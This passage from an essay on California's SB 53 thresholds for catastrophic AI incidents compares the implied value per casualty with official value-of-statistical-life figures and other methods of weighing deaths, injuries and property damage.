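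The VSL should also come from the population at risk. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, point out that the figure depends on income, so analysts also need to look at who gains and who loses. A model built in San Francisco could cause a disaster in Manchester or Manila. If analysts used local figures, the value of the same 50 deaths would vary with local incomes, even under the same law. Using one figure for everyone avoids this.

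Both sides of the comparison also need to be in the same year's dollars. SB 53's $1 billion is in the dollars of the year the incident happens, so it should be compared with the VSL for that year. If the VSL keeps rising at its recent pace, 50 deaths will be valued at about $843 million in 2030.

The comparison is between two risks, assessed before either event happens, and it holds only if they are equally likely. If a $1 billion property loss were ten times as likely as the 50 deaths, removing the property risk would be worth about 14 times as much as removing the risk of the deaths.

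The economist must also state how she values deaths that occur in the same event. If she raises the number of deaths to the power 0.84, the exponent from Rheinberger's road experiment, the total falls from $710 million to $380 million. With an exponent of 1.2, it rises to $1.55 billion, above the damage threshold.

### Whose figure

British figures lead to a very different answer. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts the average cost of a road death in Great Britain at £2.41 million and a serious injury at £271,000, in 2023 prices despite the table's title. For a death at work, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2.26 million in 2025 prices.

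For the European Union, the table uses the OECD's 2025 estimate of $8.4 million in 2022 dollars because it is more recent than the European Commission's own source of values, CE Delft's *Handbook on the External Costs of Transport* (2019). The Council of the European Union has noted that a new version of the handbook is coming. The table assumes an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound and applies the Department of Transportation's fraction for serious injuries to the HHS and OECD figures.

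| Source of the figure | One death | 50 deaths | 50 serious injuries | Deaths that equal $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, high estimate | $21.5 million | $1,075 million | $113 million | 47 |
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $710 million | $75 million | 70 |
| OECD, European Union | $8.4 million | $420 million | $44 million | 119 |
| HHS, low estimate | $6.6 million | $330 million | $35 million | 152 |
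| Transport Scotland, British roads | $3.1 million | $157 million | $18 million | 319 |
| HSE, British workplaces | $2.9 million | $147 million | No matching category | 340 |

The value of 50 deaths varies by a factor of seven across the estimates. By the high HHS estimate, 50 deaths are slightly worse than $1 billion of damage, but by the British figures they are less than a sixth as bad as that damage. The exchange rate explains little of the gap, because even at $2 to the pound, 50 British road deaths would come to only $241 million. The different price years don't explain much either. If the OECD's European figure had grown as fast as the Department of Transportation's between 2022 and 2025, it would now be about $9.5 million, and 50 deaths would come to $477 million.

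The figures also cover different things. HSE's £2.26 million consists of £1.69 million for the loss of life itself and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost production. Counting only the loss of life would lower the value for 50 deaths to about $110 million. HSE warns of considerable uncertainty and recommends testing whether a conclusion holds under different values.

Even analysts who agree on the VSL can disagree about the total cost. FIA Region I's *External costs Study* (2020), from a federation of motoring clubs, used the same VSL as the study behind the Commission's handbook, but its estimate of road accident costs was 44% lower. It treated insurance premiums as payment drivers already make for part of the harm.

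### Which way the inference runs

A reader who sees $20 million per person next to a VSL of $14.2 million may conclude that California waits for a larger loss before it reacts to deaths. The arithmetic points the other way. If

damage threshold ÷ casualty threshold > VSL

then, multiplying both sides by the casualty threshold,

damage threshold > VSL × casualty threshold

At this VSL, an incident that only kills people becomes catastrophic under California's law at a lower valued loss ($710 million) than one that only destroys property ($1 billion). The valued loss is lower still for an incident that only injures people.

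The July 2025 draft did the reverse for deaths. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was then considering a threshold of 100 people, and 100 deaths are valued at $1.42 billion. Damage would have reached its $1 billion threshold at a smaller valued loss, because the ratio of $10 million per person was below the VSL.

A legislature that valued a life at $5 million could still want developers to study deadly incidents earlier than expensive ones, perhaps because insurance can pay to replace a building. California's thresholds therefore don't imply that its legislature values a life at $20 million.

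A higher ratio also does not always make a law more protective of people. California doubled its ratio by halving its casualty threshold, which brought more deadly incidents into the definition. It could also have doubled the ratio by raising the damage threshold to $2 billion, but that would have removed some expensive incidents from the definition without adding any deadly ones.

### What the check is good for

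The comparison can catch a pair of thresholds that are far out of proportion. Suppose a bill defined a catastrophe as 1,000 deaths or $10 million of damage. The deaths would be valued at $14.2 billion, 1,420 times the damage threshold. Either the damage figure is a drafting error or the drafters had a reason for treating damage so differently, and a legislator could reasonably ask which.

A strange ratio between the damage and casualty thresholds may have a good explanation. The low damage thresholds in Europe's railway rules, for example, make sense if minor damage can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. So a strange ratio is a reason to ask the drafters to explain it, and their explanation matters more than the ratio.

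Only a large discrepancy justifies that question. A serious road injury in Britain costs about $350,000 at the exchange rate above, and the high HHS estimate for a death is $21.5 million. When a law counts deaths and serious injuries together, any ratio between those two amounts is consistent with official values for some mix of the two. California's $20 million is near the top of that range. A ratio of $20,000 or $200 million per person would be well outside it.

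The threshold ratio also shows, without the VSL, which of California's thresholds an incident will reach first if it grows worse while its mix of harms stays the same. An incident that does less than $20 million of damage per casualty will reach the casualty threshold first, and one that does more will reach the damage threshold first.

A released pathogen might cause $400,000 of property damage for each person it killed or badly hurt. By the time it had caused 50 casualties, the damage would be only $20 million, 2% of the damage threshold. A cyberattack on power stations might destroy $250 million of equipment per casualty, so it would reach the $1 billion damage threshold after four casualties. These damage rates are made up, and a cyberattack that shut down hospitals could easily reach the casualty threshold first.

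The comparison could help a company decide what to estimate. OpenAI assesses cyber risks separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and grades each by what a model could help someone do. Among the weapons risks, it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. In most biological scenarios, whether the incident met California's definition would depend on the number of casualties, and an estimate of property damage would add little. For an attack on industrial equipment, the company would need to examine the damage more closely.

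The ratio can't show whether either threshold is too high or too low. A law that defined a catastrophe as five casualties or $100 million of damage would have the same ratio as California's, $20 million per person, and so would a law that required 5,000 casualties or $100 billion. But the first law would cover incidents a thousand times smaller than the second. For the same reason, the ratio can't be used to rank laws by the value of life implied by each.

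Break-even analysis can help decide where to set a threshold, if someone knows what the law costs. Suppose California lowered its casualty threshold to 25, and developers had to spend $2 million a year assessing the extra risks. An accident that killed 35 people would count as a $497 million loss. The change would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident about every 250 years.

### Other ways to weigh unlike harms

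Researchers and governments have methods for comparing different kinds of harm. In one made-up incident, a chemical release kills 40 people, seriously injures 100 and does $50 million of damage. In another, a cyberattack destroys $1.5 billion of equipment and hurts nobody. Both meet California's definition, so nobody applying the law has to decide which is worse. At the Department of Transportation's values, the harm from the chemical release totals $767 million, which makes the cyberattack about twice as bad.

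In a **person trade-off**, researchers ask people how many cases of one harm would be as bad as a given number of cases of another. Respondents don't have to imagine paying for their own safety, so their answers depend less on what they can afford. Suppose they judge five serious injuries to be as bad as one death and, when asked a similar question about property, judge $400 million of damage to be as bad as ten deaths. The chemical release is then as bad as about 61 deaths (40 for the dead, 20 for the injured and just over one for the damage). The cyberattack is as bad as 37.5 deaths, so the order reverses and the chemical release ranks as worse.

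People's answers may be inconsistent. Someone who equates one death with five serious injuries, and one serious injury with 20 minor ones, ought to equate a death with 100 minor injuries. Asked directly, she might say 10,000, or refuse to give a number. Researchers who exclude refusals also exclude everyone who thinks deaths and property damage can't be traded off at all. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual British officials use to appraise policies, warns that survey answers about what people would pay are often biased or inconsistent. Questions about which disasters are equally bad are at least as unfamiliar to people, so their answers may have the same problems.

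**Weighted scales.** Some national risk assessments score each kind of harm on a scale that runs from the mildest outcome to the worst one considered plausible. Officials can then give each scale a weight, according to how much it matters to go from one end to the other. Suppose a committee agrees on these:

| Harm | Worst outcome on the scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 100 |
| Serious injuries | 5,000 | 80 |
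| Damage | $20 billion | 60 |

The chemical release causes 4% of the worst-case number of deaths, which gives it 4 points. It gets another 1.6 points for injuries and 0.15 for damage, for a total of 5.75. The cyberattack causes 7.5% of the worst-case damage, which gives it 4.5 points, so the chemical release is worse by this method too.

The committee has valued a death at about $33 million, because a death adds 0.1 points and $1 billion of damage adds 3, though it may believe it has avoided putting a price on life. This value also depends on where each scale ends. If the committee extended the damage scale to $40 billion and forgot to raise its weight, the implied value of a death would double. The cyberattack would then score only 2.25 points, even though the committee still considered it just as bad.

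Social welfare functions, Adler's preferred method for pandemics, can take account of who bears a loss. Suppose everyone has the same wealth and utility function as the woman with $1.8 million in the earlier example. If the cyberattack's cost is spread over 39 million Californians, each loses about $38, and the total loss of wellbeing equals that of about 106 deaths. If 1,000 people lose $1.5 million each instead, the total equals that of about 227 deaths, because each dollar lost reduces wellbeing more when a person has less left. If the chemical release's damage is spread evenly, the loss of wellbeing equals that of about 54 deaths.

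A social welfare function also depends much less on the victims' incomes. With the same utility function, someone with a tenth of the woman's wealth has a VSL of about $1 million, 93% below hers, but the poorer person's loss of wellbeing from dying would be only 29% smaller. This would make the method attractive for disasters that could strike both rich and poor countries.

An analyst making the comparison needs to know who would be hurt and who would pay, and nobody drafting a definition of catastrophe knows that. She also has to choose a utility function and decide whether to give extra weight to people who are badly off. Another analyst could make different choices and get the opposite ranking.

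| Method | Chemical release | Cyberattack | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL and injury fractions | $767 million | $1.5 billion | Cyberattack |
| Person trade-off | As bad as 61 deaths | As bad as 37.5 deaths | Chemical release |
| Weighted scales | 5.75 points | 4.5 points | Chemical release |
| Social welfare function, loss spread evenly | As bad as 54 deaths | As bad as 106 deaths | Cyberattack |
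| Social welfare function, attack's cost falls on 1,000 people | As bad as 54 deaths | As bad as 227 deaths | Cyberattack |

The survey answers and the committee's weights are invented, so the table doesn't show which incident is worse. But each method's ranking of the incidents depends on an exchange rate that somebody had to supply.

Health economists have another common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. It puts deaths and injuries on the same scale, but comparing them with property damage still requires a price per QALY. Britain uses more than one price, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). The health department uses £70,000 when it appraises policies, well above the health service's usual £20,000 to £30,000. A death that deprives someone of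 40 healthy years would be valued at £800,000 using the lowest of these prices and £2.8 million using the highest. The committee also asks who gets to define quality of life, since the ratings often come from surveys or models rather than the preferences of the person concerned.

### The case for the VSL

Defenders of the VSL can accept every complaint about it and still point out that its rivals rest on much less evidence. The OECD found more than 4,000 estimates of the VSL to combine, but nobody has comparable evidence on how many deaths are as bad as $1 billion of damage. A drafter who wanted to use a person trade-off would have to commission a survey, and opponents could attack every question in it.

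The value's official standing also matters, because a government that uses one value for roads, railways and factories can't easily pick a different one to get the answer it wants on AI. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, the British government said it uses a common value for preventing a fatality and raises it every year with inflation and real income. One reason HM Treasury gives for having a figure is that leaving safety out of an appraisal would in effect give it a value of zero.

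These are good reasons for using the VSL to decide how much to spend on a precaution, but weaker reasons for using it to judge a pair of thresholds. HM Treasury doesn't intend its figure for emergencies or rescues. Most of the 4,000 estimates concern jobs, products and illnesses that people already know, and very few concern an event that kills 50 strangers at once.

Officials can also list different kinds of harm in separate columns. For defence, where the benefits are hard to measure in money, British officials usually look for the cheapest way to achieve a given result. HM Treasury's standard summary table has room for unpriced effects, partly to stop ministers from choosing by a single ratio of benefits to costs. A committee reviewing SB 53 could make a similar table of plausible incidents, showing the deaths, injuries and damage in each and whether the law would cover it. Its members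 would still have to decide which incidents the definition should cover, but they would not first have to agree on a monetary value for a death.
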